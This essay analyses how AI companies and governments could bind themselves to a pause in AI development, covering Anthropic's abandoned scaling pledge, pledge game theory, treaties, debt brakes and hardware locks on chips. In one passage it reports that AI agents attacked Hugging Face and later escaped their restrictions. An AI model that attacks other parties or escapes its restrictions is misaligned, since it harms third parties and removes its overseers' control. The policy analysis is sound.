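Under the policy, paused training could resume once the right safeguards existed. This was realistic for level 3, and Anthropic met the standard. Karnofsky credits the policy with getting many departments to work together on stopping people from tricking the models into giving dangerous help, and he thinks this would not have happened otherwise. For higher levels, nobody knew whether the safeguards were possible, so a pause might never have ended.

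The remaining gap in Anthropic's pledge was that it did not bind competitors. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund, but Anthropic could not hold any of them to a pause. The reason Anthropic gave for releasing itself from the pledge was almost entirely about competitors. This was competitive pressure rather than temptation in the strict sense, so binding one company more tightly would have been the wrong remedy.

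Commercial temptation may also have influenced the decision. Many of the people who decided that pausing alone would be a mistake own shares in a company that would have lost a great deal by pausing. Their argument could still be sound, and Williams and Freund, who have no such stake, largely accept it. They compare three options: keeping the promise and falling behind, formally keeping it but then invoking the exception for careless competitors, or dropping it openly. They prefer the last, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause, but they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the accompanying reports.

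### Pauses that nobody had promised

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he did not believe any leading AI company would pause alone for long because its own policy required it. Within months, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some work, though neither did so to keep an earlier promise.

OpenAI paused work in August, after its agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face in July. It paused again in September, after later cases in which agents escaped their restrictions. Anthropic paused only part of its work. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit that he was wrong about the company if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, but a partial pause probably doesn't meet that test.

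These pauses are evidence against the strongest form of the race argument, that no company can stop while its rivals continue. OpenAI stopped important work twice in two months without waiting for anyone else. Deciding at the time also let the company fit each pause to what had just gone wrong, whereas anyone writing a policy in 2023 could only guess what would go wrong.

But the pauses are weak evidence on whether companies need to bind themselves against temptation. In the model of present bias, a decision-maker yields to temptation when the gain is immediate and the loss comes later. OpenAI faced the reverse in July 2026. The AI agents had already attacked another company, so the loss of trust and the prospect of investigations were immediate, while the profits from its next model were still some way off. Present bias would push a company in that position towards pausing. A harder test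 would be a model that had done no visible harm, was ready to sell, and worried only the people who had studied it closely.

OpenAI also chose when each pause began, what it covered and how long it would last. Even if the pauses were sincere and useful, they therefore gave outsiders no assurance about the next one. Stopping after an accident shows only that a company can stop after that kind of accident. If the first serious failure of a more capable system could not be undone, a pause in response would come too late.

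### Pledges with and without penalties

The accord the White House reached with AI companies in September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. Outside auditors could serve as the independent judge that Anthropic's policy lacked. But auditors can only report violations, so someone else would need the power to act on their reports.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory to model developers racing to be first with a powerful technology. Each developer can take precautions, which slow it down, or skip them and risk a disaster. Developers tend to copy whatever has worked well for others. They can also pledge to act safely, and either the other developers or an institution may punish those who break their pledge. Pledges backed by such punishment reduced dangerous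 behaviour and led to good outcomes across the scenarios the researchers considered.

A simpler example with invented numbers shows why the penalty matters. Suppose two companies each earn 5 if both are careful and 2 if both are reckless. If only one is reckless, it earns 7 and the careful one earns 0. Each does better by being reckless whatever the other does, so both end up with 2. A pledge alone changes nothing, because a company that has signed can still earn 7 by cheating. Now suppose the pledge takes effect only if both sign, and a company that then cheats loses 3. Cheating on a careful partner now earns 4 instead of 5, so both keep their word. Both also have a reason to sign, since they each earn 5 instead of 2.

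The pledge works in this model because it binds both companies and someone collects the penalty. Anthropic's policy had neither feature. Critics could damage the company's reputation, but that penalty was too small if it hurt the company less than a pause would have. Han and colleagues prefer penalties for broken pledges to penalties for all risky behaviour, because penalising all risky behaviour can hold back useful innovation when the risk is low. But if only broken pledges are penalised, a real developer that expects to cheat may refuse to sign and carry on legally.

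### From a company to a society

Anthropic was founded by people worried about AI and still could not keep itself bound by its pledge, but this does not show that every society would fail too. A government can license, inspect and fine a company, which the company cannot do to itself. It can also bind all the companies in its territory at once, which removes the domestic part of the race that Anthropic gave as its reason. Laws in California, New York and the European Union already draw on the companies' frameworks, although Karnofsky notes that regulators have mostly been willing to require only what developers were already doing.

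A society that tries to restrain itself, however, is closer to Anthropic's position. A legislature that can repeal a pause by an ordinary vote resembles a board that can amend its own policy, and a country whose rivals have not stopped will hear the same argument that Anthropic's board heard. The record of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* is therefore evidence against premise 3, that some device can keep a pause in place, when the device is only a public promise. It is not evidence about treaties or limits built into hardware, which work differently.

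The Anthropic case also provides little evidence about premise 4. The public would have gained most from Anthropic's restraint but had no vote on adopting or changing the policy, so its complaint is that Anthropic broke a promise to it. Voters who lifted a national pause would be changing a rule that they themselves lived under. They would be breaking a promise to outsiders only if they had made one, for example in a treaty.

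The critics' response bears on premise 5. If an earlier judgement had a better claim simply because it came first, they should have demanded that Anthropic keep its promise and pause. Mowshowitz reports that essentially nobody did so on that ground alone. Habryka wants Anthropic to stop building more powerful models and campaign for a general pause, but he thinks that stopping because of the old policy would be a mistake. He thinks the company was right to abandon an unworkable promise, and that people are right to hold it to account for having made one. So even people who felt betrayed by the change held Anthropic answerable in 2026 for its 2023 decision without treating that decision as binding.

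## How firmly laws, treaties and hardware can bind

Anthropic's board could undo the company's pledge to pause by amending its own policy. A society that wants to hold itself to a pause needs something stronger, because premise 3 requires a device that will hold when the temptation comes. Ulysses could not untie his ropes. Rules are softer than ropes, as Sánchez-Cuenca points out, because they stop working once enough people expect nobody to follow them. But they can make release slow and expensive, and some do this much better than others:

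| Device | How it binds | What it takes to undo it | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statute | Officials and courts apply it until the legislature changes it | A majority vote | The legislature repeals it or adds exceptions |
| Delegation to an independent body | People with different incentives make the decision | A vote to take the power back, or new appointments | Politicians regain control, or the body pursues its own aims |
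| Supermajority or constitutional rule | A minority can block repeal | Often two thirds of the legislature | A broad coalition forms |
| Treaty | Other countries can object and retaliate | Notice to the other members, or their consent | A member leaves or cheats |
| Technical lock | Equipment refuses to do the forbidden thing | Breaking the lock, or building equipment without one | Someone finds a flaw or an unlocked machine |

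The order is approximate. Some treaties let a member leave after a few months' notice, which can be much easier than amending a constitution.

### Statutes, regulators and constitutions

In 1985 the US Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act to balance the federal budget by 1991. The act required automatic spending cuts if the deficit went too far above its target. But Congress exempted some crucial programmes, changed the schedule in 1987 and repealed the law in 1990. The deficit in 1991 was $265 billion. Sánchez-Cuenca thinks the law lacked credibility mainly because Congress could repeal it by the same procedure it had used to pass it.

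Legislatures find it hard to bind themselves by law because they can repeal the laws they pass. David Law (2005), in *The Paradox of Omnipotence*, compares this problem to the question of whether God can make a stone that he cannot lift. If the British Parliament can make or repeal any law, it cannot make one that it is unable to repeal. When Law wrote, Britain had belonged to the European Union and its predecessors for more than thirty years, but he expected British courts to honour an act of Parliament to withdraw. Parliament later passed one, and Britain left in 2020.

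A legislature may keep a promise even if nobody can force it to. American courts cannot compel Congress to pay judgments against the federal government, but when the Supreme Court considered this in 1962, Congress had refused to pay only fifteen times in seventy years. According to David Law, a record like this can be enough for a commitment that only has to persuade other people, such as lenders. It is not enough for the self-binding argument, because a society that distrusts its own later choices needs a commitment that will actually restrain them.

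Delegation can help by moving a decision to people who don't face the temptation. In 1930 the US Congress, whose members were each under pressure from local industries, set a very high tariff. In 1934 Congress voted, by 274 to 111 in the House and 57 to 33 in the Senate, to let the president lower tariffs through agreements with other countries. A legislature could similarly let a commission of unelected members serving long fixed terms decide which AI training runs to license. But the legislature could take that power back by an ordinary vote, unless a constitution protected the commission.

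Constitutional rules are firmer because a minority can block their repeal. Some constitutions go further. Article 79 of the German constitution, for example, forbids amendments to certain basic principles. Sánchez-Cuenca argues that parliament could get around this by first amending Article 79 itself, although most German constitutional lawyers deny this.

### Three trade-offs

Sánchez-Cuenca finds that the devices that bind best are also the hardest to obtain and the most awkward to use. He describes three trade-offs, all of which matter for AI.

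The obstacles that make a commitment credible also make it less likely to be adopted. When many factions in a legislature can block a bill, any law that passes will be hard to repeal, but a bill probably won't pass in the first place. Treaties can be an exception in the United States, where two thirds of the senators present must approve them but presidents have withdrawn from several on their own authority, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. An AI treaty could therefore be very hard for the United States to join but easy to leave.

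One solution is to adopt a rule by a simple majority and require a larger one to repeal it, if such entrenchment is legitimate. Another is to act in an exceptional moment, such as a war or an economic crisis, when two thirds of legislators briefly agree on something they would normally dispute. For AI, that moment might come just after an accident. The commitment would then be credible because the conditions that produced it had passed, but the majority behind it might have acted out of fear rather than sober judgment, which would weaken premise 1.

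The more someone needs a commitment, the less likely it is to solve the problem. Sánchez-Cuenca takes this point from the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who observes that Ulysses gave his orders before he heard the Sirens, whereas governments have usually heard them already when they bind themselves. Suppose a government wants to stop subsidising a mining company, and the miners respond with violent protests. To end the conflict, it may promise years of further subsidies and make the promise binding because the miners don't trust it. The pressure that made a commitment necessary has then led the government to commit to the opposite of what it wanted. A government that depended on AI companies for growth and tax revenue might likewise guarantee them chips and electricity for twenty years instead of agreeing to a pause.

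Some commitments avoid this problem. A government that wants to cooperate but fears that others will cheat has no reason to choose a bad agreement. People can also learn from earlier temptations. A king who seized his subjects' money in past wars and regretted the consequences can bind himself in peacetime. A society cannot learn about superintelligence this way, although it could learn from how it handled less dangerous systems.

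Delegation also involves a trade-off. An independent body must be able to refuse its creator's requests, or it will do whatever its creator would have done anyway, but that freedom also lets it use its power against its creator. Sánchez-Cuenca blames measures by Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, for the collapse of coalition governments in 1966 and 1982. An AI commission that politicians could not dismiss might keep a pause going long after the danger had passed, or end it because its members had become friendly with the industry. In 1934, Congress compromised by letting the president cut tariffs by no more than half and having that power lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it.

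### Germany's debt brake

In 1997, after American politicians had repeatedly failed to add a balanced-budget requirement to the constitution, Sánchez-Cuenca opposed the idea because it would protect one economic policy from voters instead of setting the rules by which they choose policies. In 2009 Germany adopted a similar rule, the debt brake.

The Bundestag, Germany's lower house of parliament, approved the constitutional debt brake on 29 May 2009 by 418 votes to 109, with 48 abstentions. The upper house, which represents the states, agreed two weeks later. From 2016 the federal government could run a deficit of at most 0.35 per cent of GDP after allowing for the business cycle, and from 2020 the states could run none. In an emergency, a majority of all members of the Bundestag could suspend the limit, as happened for 2020 to 2023. The rule constrained the government in November 2023, when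 the constitutional court stopped it from moving €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. A year later the governing coalition broke up in a dispute over the budget.

Friedrich Merz, who had defended the debt brake during the campaign, won the election of February 2025. Within days he wanted to loosen it, mainly to pay for defence. In the new Bundestag, the far-right AfD and the Left would have 216 of the 630 seats, slightly more than the third needed to block an amendment. So Merz turned to the outgoing members, whose term had a few days left. On 18 March they approved the change by 512 votes to 206, with 489 required. Three days later the upper house approved it with 53 of its 69 votes. Most defence spending above 1 per cent of GDP and a new €500 billion infrastructure fund are now exempt from the limit. The states may now borrow up to 0.35 per cent of GDP between them.

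For almost sixteen years, the two-thirds requirement kept governments from loosening the debt brake, until a broad coalition formed to do so. Some of its reasons were new, since Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022 and Europeans had begun to doubt that the United States would defend them. The infrastructure fund seems to come more from the ordinary wish to spend that the debt brake was supposed to restrain. A two-thirds requirement allows a change for either reason if enough legislators vote for it.

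An outgoing parliament approved a measure that its elected successor might have blocked, and the successor would now need a two-thirds majority to reverse it. The same could happen to an AI pause unless the law required two votes with an election in between.

### Leaving the landmine treaty

States that joined the 1997 landmine treaty promised never to use, make or keep anti-personnel mines. By early 2025 more than 160 states had joined, but Russia had not.

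On the same day as the vote in Berlin, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the treaty. They argued that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their soldiers might need the mines. Finland's government announced two weeks later that it would leave too. All five parliaments agreed by large majorities, and the withdrawals took effect six months after each country gave notice:

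| Country | Vote in parliament (2025) | For and against | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 16 April | 66–14 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 8 May | 107–0 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 4 June | 81–1 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 19 June | 157–18 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland (lower house) | 25 June | 413–15 | 20 February 2026 |

Ukraine, already at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty makes no provision for this.

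These countries joined the treaty when an invasion seemed unlikely, and they left after Russia attacked a neighbour and laid mines across large parts of it. They were responding to new facts rather than yielding to temptation in the strict sense, though people who oppose landmines because of the civilians they kill may still think the decision wrong. The treaty could not have bound these countries for long in any case.

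Destroying its landmines may have bound Finland more than the mine-ban treaty did. Finland destroyed about a million mines after it joined in 2012. It could leave the treaty with a vote and six months' notice, but it would still have to replace the mines. If members of an AI agreement dismantled chips, they would be similarly constrained even after leaving.

### The Antarctic mining ban

In 1988 the states that govern Antarctica by treaty agreed on a convention that would have allowed mining under supervision. Australia and France refused to ratify it, and in October 1991 the treaty states signed a protocol in Madrid that bans all mineral activity except scientific research. The ban took effect in 1998, and no member has left.

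The ban on mining in Antarctica has no expiry date, although many people believe it ends in 2048. Before 2048, only a unanimous decision of the consultative parties, the states with a vote on Antarctic affairs, can change it. From 2048, any one of them can call a conference to review the protocol that contains the ban. An amendment would then need the support of a majority of the parties to the protocol, including three quarters of the 26 states that had a vote in 1991. To take effect, it would need ratification by three quarters of the current consultative parties, including all 26 of those states. Mining would also remain illegal until a binding system for regulating it was in force.

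These are stricter requirements than Germany's two thirds or the landmine treaty's six months' notice, but the ban has never faced a comparable test. Most of the continent lies under about two kilometres of ice, nobody has found a deposit there worth the cost of extracting, and no town depends on Antarctic mining. The countries most able to open a mine, including the United States, Russia and China, are all members, so none of them has seen a non-member profit from mining there. The ban also lets governments avoid a quarrel over who owns the land. Germans, by contrast, wanted to spend more almost every year, and Finland shares a long border with a country that uses landmines.

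The agreement that survived was therefore the hardest to undo and the least tempting to break, and its members had no rival outside it. Three cases cannot show which of these mattered most, but the weak temptation would probably have been enough by itself, because governments don't need much restraining from an activity that would lose money.

The ban's timing is a more useful lesson. Countries agreed to it before any company had invested in a mine, so if somebody finds a valuable deposit in 2040, the strict rules will already be in place. An AI pause could have had this advantage around 2010. A pause that began now would face a strong temptation to keep building and an industry that has already invested heavily. It would also face rivals outside the agreement unless nearly every capable country joined.

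### Enforcing a ban on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues assume that the members of their proposed agreement would not trust each other. They would start by finding existing AI chips, using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence services and whistleblowers. Tracking new chips should be easier because few factories can make them. Inspectors would stay at the data centres to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

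The agreement would also limit further training of existing models to 10^23 operations. In permitted medium-sized training runs, developers could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. Inspectors would interview researchers too. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI.

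They include the research ban reluctantly, but without it the limits on chips would soon fail. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today, the most the agreement allows, would take only 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without any monitoring.

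Any unauthorised training above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence. Members would respond with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and if these failed they could take other measures to disrupt the project. States outside the agreement could not buy AI chips. The agreement's governing council would act only by consensus, so neither the United States nor China could loosen the limits alone. Each would serve as Ulysses's crew for the other, with instructions to refuse a request for release.

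That arrangement would be fairly strong against a small country but weaker against the United States or China, because enforcing it would mean restraining a nuclear power that had decided to leave. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) identifies a further difficulty while studying a different promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A state can bind itself by arranging to be penalized if it breaks the promise. But a country that expects powerful AI to make it vastly richer and stronger may accept almost any penalty, since even an enormous fine may seem trivial afterwards. Its leaders may also change, or want different things once they are close to so much power. The same reasoning applies to a pause, where sanctions would be least effective against a country that expected superintelligence to free it from dependence on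 trade.

Patell and Guest contrast such penalties with what they call foreclosure guarantees, measures that make the forbidden action difficult or impossible. Destroying the world's AI chips would come close to one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement leaves the chips in place, so a country that expelled the inspectors might be able to train a dangerous system quickly. If the chips and the factories that make them were destroyed, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. That would make the commitment more credible, but people would lose the AI systems they already use, and hardly any government would sign.

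An AI treaty might have to be more reliable than the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which has 191 members and has probably kept the number of nuclear powers low. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea built them after leaving. The world has survived all four cases, but if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, it might not survive one failure of an AI treaty.

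### Rules built into the chips

A lock inside the chip could enforce a rule without anyone having to decide to impose sanctions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed design. A tamper-proof case would enclose each AI chip and a second, smaller processor that monitors all data going in and out of the chip. This guarantee processor could certify facts about the chip's work without revealing the details, for example that a model took less than a stated amount of computing to train. It could also block work that broke a rule. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys, and it could destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

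Different parties, from a chip's owner to a group of governments, could control the chip's rules. In one version, which closely resembles Ulysses's ropes, an owner could commit a chip to a set of rules for a fixed time. Even the owner could not cancel them early, and others could verify from the chip that the commitment was in force.

Suppose the United States and China each locked their chips for two years so that they could not run training above 10^24 operations. Each could also promise to renew the lock six months before it expired, so that the other side would have some warning if it didn't. Neither would want to lock all its chips first, so Petrie and colleagues suggest that they take turns, each locking a small share at a time to limit its risk in any one round.

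Only parts of this system existed in April 2025. Some commercial chips could already encrypt the data they were processing and certify how they were configured. Researchers had used these features to test a model while hiding the model from the testers and the questions from its developer. But Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had not yet extended these protections to work split across several of its chips, as training a large model requires.

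The hardware case that could withstand a government's engineers was still only a design, as were the methods for checking a complicated training run across thousands of chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect the work to take several years and say early versions might be less secure. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide "pause button" that combines limits built into chips with chip registries and export controls. They also accept that some of their mechanisms are not ready to use, particularly those that require changes to hardware.

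Even a perfect lock would bind only the chips that had it. A country with its own chip factories could make new ones without locks and gradually leave the agreement, so the locks would mainly give other countries time to notice. Petrie and colleagues use a simple model to estimate when a country would have no reason to cheat. Their agreement is stable if cheating gives at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race, racing carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and victory is not much more than 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe both count as zero, cheating is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1. A government that thought victory would be three times as good as the existing balance would cheat.

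### When the rule is wrong

Ulysses knew what danger he was binding himself against, but people who build a computing limit into chips may misjudge which AI training is dangerous. If engineers found a safe way to train a medical model using twice the permitted computing, a chip owner who had committed to the limit for two years would have to wait for the commitment to expire, however good the evidence of safety was. A three-month commitment would shorten the wait, but an owner tempted to exceed the limit would never be more than three months from being free to do so.

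Someone may also need to repair the system. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could stop working unless they received a software update every few months, which would let engineers fix security flaws. But if the people who approve the updates can also change the rules, the restrictions will last only as long as those people choose to keep them. The restrictions might still be quite hard to loosen if several rival governments had to sign each change. If nobody could change the rules, any error or loophole would last until the commitment expired. The designers face this problem with the short list of harmless tasks that a chip might always be free to perform. Such a list would protect owners from an authority that tried to shut them down, but nobody could reliably correct it later.

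A government could also abuse the power to change the rules or to withhold permission to run the chips. It could shut down a critic's computers as easily as a dangerous laboratory's. Petrie and colleagues propose to reduce this risk by requiring several major states to approve each rule.

David Law thinks scholars have paid too little attention to this kind of danger, which he calls overcommitment. They worry that governments can't make their promises believable, and overlook the possibility that a remedy for this could permanently cripple a government. He illustrates the danger with an imaginary country where nobody may ever divorce and adulterers go to prison.

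### Agreements that must outlast great change

Lawyers have long had to write contracts for a future they can't foresee. In an American case from the 1940s, a business had rented a neon sign for a long term before wartime lighting restrictions made it useless at night. In *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, O'Keefe asks how agreements written before advanced AI arrives could still serve their purpose afterwards.

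He separates three difficulties. In the first, people know the possible results but not which will occur, as with a coin toss. In the second, they don't know the possible results either, as when someone draws a die from a bag without knowing how many sides it has. In the third, they know where they are going but not what they will find, as when someone travels to a country they have never visited. A contract that spells out what to do in each case works only for the first difficulty. Advanced AI could present all three at once, and quickly.

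O’Keefe concludes that the parties should agree in advance to accept certain decisions that people will make later, and should set limits on those decisions now. He describes five legal tools for this, each of which could have a use in an AI pause:

| Tool | How it works | Possible use in an AI pause |
|---|---|---|
| Option | One party may not withdraw an offer, so the other can accept it later | Members keep a right to join any future joint AI project |
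| Impossibility doctrines | Parties are free of their obligations if circumstances change dramatically | The pause ends if a country outside it builds superintelligence anyway |
| Contractual standard | Deliberately loose wording requires different things in different circumstances | Members must make their best efforts to stop dangerous training, by whatever method |
| Renegotiation | Parties drop an obligation in certain circumstances and expect to agree on another | Members set a new limit when training becomes much more efficient |
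| Third-party resolution | An outsider makes a binding decision | A panel decides whether a new technique counts as training |

Each tool also gives members something to exploit if they are tempted to resume development. A government could claim that circumstances had changed dramatically. This is difficult under international law, where the excuse is generally valid only for fundamental changes that the parties did not foresee, and everyone who signed an AI treaty would have foreseen rapid progress. A promise to renegotiate gives an advantage to whichever side prefers what happens if the talks fail. A panel of outsiders brings back the trade-off between independence and control.

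Any limit on computing will need adjusting, because better methods let developers do more with the same amount. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts revise the limit regularly, partly by testing how much computing a model needs to reach a given level of performance. They point out that the European Commission can already update the thresholds in the EU's AI law without a full vote of the European Parliament. But experts who can lower a limit can usually raise it too, and companies would have good reason to lobby them to do so.

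These tools work poorly with hardware locks. A chip can count operations and stop at a set limit, but it has no way to measure whether a government has made its best efforts or whether researchers have shown that superintelligence is safe. Petrie and colleagues note that a chip used to search software for weaknesses can't detect whether its user means to repair or exploit them. Premise 3 is therefore most plausible for a simple numerical limit that lasts a few years, among countries that each want the others to keep it. People would have to keep reinterpreting a pause that lasted decades, and they could face the same temptations the pause was meant to guard against.

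## Who may end a pause, and on what conditions

Odysseus's crew knew when to untie him because anyone on board could see that they had passed the island, without asking him whether the Sirens' song still affected him.

The end of the danger from AI would be harder to recognise than the end of the danger to Ulysses, which passed once his ship was out of range of the Sirens. Superintelligence would be as dangerous in the tenth year of a pause as in the first unless people had learned to build it safely. They would probably learn this gradually and disagree about how much they had learned. Somebody would have to decide when they had learned enough, and could end the pause too early or keep it going for ever.

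### How earlier treaties end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper from July, examines how an AI treaty should end. It assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap training compute, and that a few weaker countries remain outside the treaty. It also assumes that nobody can switch off anyone else's chips, so members comply mainly to protect their reputations.

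Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them specifies a finding that would end it because its purpose had been achieved. Mostly they set out how a member can leave while the problem remains. The drafters may have seen no need for such a clause, since nobody expects stockpiling anthrax to become safe. But many supporters of an AI pause would welcome superintelligence if it were safe, so their treaty needs one, and there is hardly any precedent for it.

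New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, shows that an agreement with a fixed term can end without any finding that the risk has fallen. It ran for ten years, and the two countries extended it by the five years it allowed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has since expired at the end of its term, although no one had found that nuclear war was less likely.

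Finke proposes four criteria for a good release condition:

- Accuracy: it is met when the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to meet it on paper or somebody tries to stop it being met.
- Verifiability: all members can tell whether it has been met.
- Preservation of sovereignty: a member that changes its mind about AI still has a plausible way out. Without one, it is more likely to cheat.
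- Precedent: something similar has worked in an earlier treaty.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they also expect large economic benefits from it. The paper grades seven options:

| Release condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
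|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that members specify later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

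These grades are one researcher's judgement, but the pattern is plausible. Anyone can check whether a set date has passed, but the date contains no information about AI. Progress in preparedness, which means better safety research and a society readier for cyberattacks or mass unemployment, is the only option with a high grade for accuracy. Its medium grade for verifiability may be generous, because Finke also calls measuring such progress an open problem.

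### Dates, majorities and emergencies

A fixed term with a vote on renewal at least forces people to reconsider the pause. But companies would prepare for the deadline, as with Madison's expiring laws. Finke notes that members might have to extend the limits to cover those preparations. Anyone who wanted to influence the vote would also know when to lobby.

A ceiling on compute also loosens during the term as training becomes more efficient. Unless members also restrict research, as Scher and colleagues propose, much of the limit will disappear without anyone deciding to lift it.

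A supermajority requirement is even less closely connected to the danger. Its supporters assume that 55 per cent of legislators are more likely to give in to temptation than 67 per cent, and that good evidence of safety would persuade nearly everyone. The second assumption is doubtful, because if a third of legislators represent people whose jobs the pause protects, they may vote to keep it whatever researchers have found.

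The strictest version of this requirement between states is unanimity. Scher and colleagues would let their treaty change only if the United States and China both agreed. All members could attend a review conference every three years, but the other countries could only recommend changes. Either government could therefore keep the pause going for any reason, including that its rival had been ahead when the pause began.

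Many arms treaties also let a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and North Korea invoked one to withdraw from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, although many other members do not accept that it has left. A Ulysses contract with this clause would have the crew untie Odysseus whenever he decided that the situation was extraordinary. The clause still delays withdrawal, so how well it binds a state depends largely on the length of the notice period.

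Finke recommends that members give four months' notice before withdrawing from the treaty. If a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips for a training run at the ceiling and starts to build a data centre, members should be able to withdraw in time to stay ahead. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, so a longer notice period could leave members bound while their rival trained its model. Four months is short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 that earlier researchers had analysed. Finke adds that the figure would change if members could anticipate such a project, or if people learned to build data centres faster. If no capable country were outside the treaty, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

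Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that a country could leave without being released from the pause. They ask for twelve months' notice because they worry about what the country might do after leaving. During that year, it would have to hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable. If it still tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could sabotage or bomb the project as a last resort.

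A short notice period lets members leave quickly if a rival outside the treaty threatens them, while a long one gives them time to respond if another member decides to leave. A treaty that almost every capable country had joined could use a long period, because it would have few outside rivals.

### When circumstances change

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets general rules for treaties, lets the parties end any treaty if all of them consent, so even a pause treaty written to allow no release could legally be ended this way. If a treaty has no exit clause, one party normally cannot leave alone unless the parties meant to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies it.

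Article 62 of the convention offers one further way out, for a fundamental change of circumstances. A state can rely on it only if:

- the parties did not foresee the change;
- the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent to the treaty; and
- the change radically transforms the extent of what they still have to do.

The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* says that states can invoke this rule only in exceptional circumstances. The note concerns an energy treaty that protects existing investments for twenty years after a member leaves. The best-known case on the rule concerns dams on the Danube that Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build in 1977. Hungary terminated the agreement in May 1992, arguing that communism had fallen, that the project no longer made economic sense and that environmental knowledge had advanced.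 The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in 1997. It held, among other things, that the new environmental knowledge had not been completely unforeseen and that the treaty already allowed the parties to take account of it.

A government that wanted to leave an AI pause because researchers had made superintelligence safe would probably lose for the same reason. The members would have foreseen that discovery, since they were waiting for it. Finke thinks the most likely case for Article 62 is an outside country gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But Finke's own treaty would contain a withdrawal clause written for that event, so its members could hardly claim that they hadn't foreseen it. Their obligations would also be unchanged, though more dangerous to keep.

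Invoking Article 62 would also be slow. Under the convention's official text, published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO 1980), disputes about the article can go to a panel of five conciliators. Appointing the panel can take four months and its report another twelve, and the report is not binding. When Argentina ratified the convention, it declared that it did not accept changed circumstances as a ground for leaving a treaty. Countries that want to be able to end a pause when the facts change should therefore write that condition into the treaty.

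### The two conditions of the 2025 statement

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 has the best-known release clause. It calls for a prohibition that lasts until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The clause does not specify who would certify that either condition has been met.

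The signatories differ on what they signed. The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that the statement is not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. On this reading, a company could sell superintelligence once it had shown it to be safe, as with a new drug.

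Critics expect the conditions to work as a permanent ban. Mowshowitz collected some reactions in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. One reader asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had advised the White House on AI, said he would have kept quiet if the statement had just said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The release clause worried him because he could not see how existing research could continue in practice under such a rule. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, was surprised because he had assumed the clause was a concession to people like Ball.

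Ball's worry is serious for anyone who tries to make the clause precise. Scher and colleagues suggest that ending a pause might require, among other things, a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But they also think the hardest of these problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. During a pause, researchers could build that record only on weaker systems. Scientists would then have to judge how far success with those systems carries over to superintelligence, which is the question they disagree on most.

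The condition is even stricter than that, because scientists would have to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, not only that it could be. An alignment researcher can judge whether a method works. But whether a company in a hurry will use it properly depends on managers, regulators and competitors, so a consensus of computer scientists is weak evidence about that.

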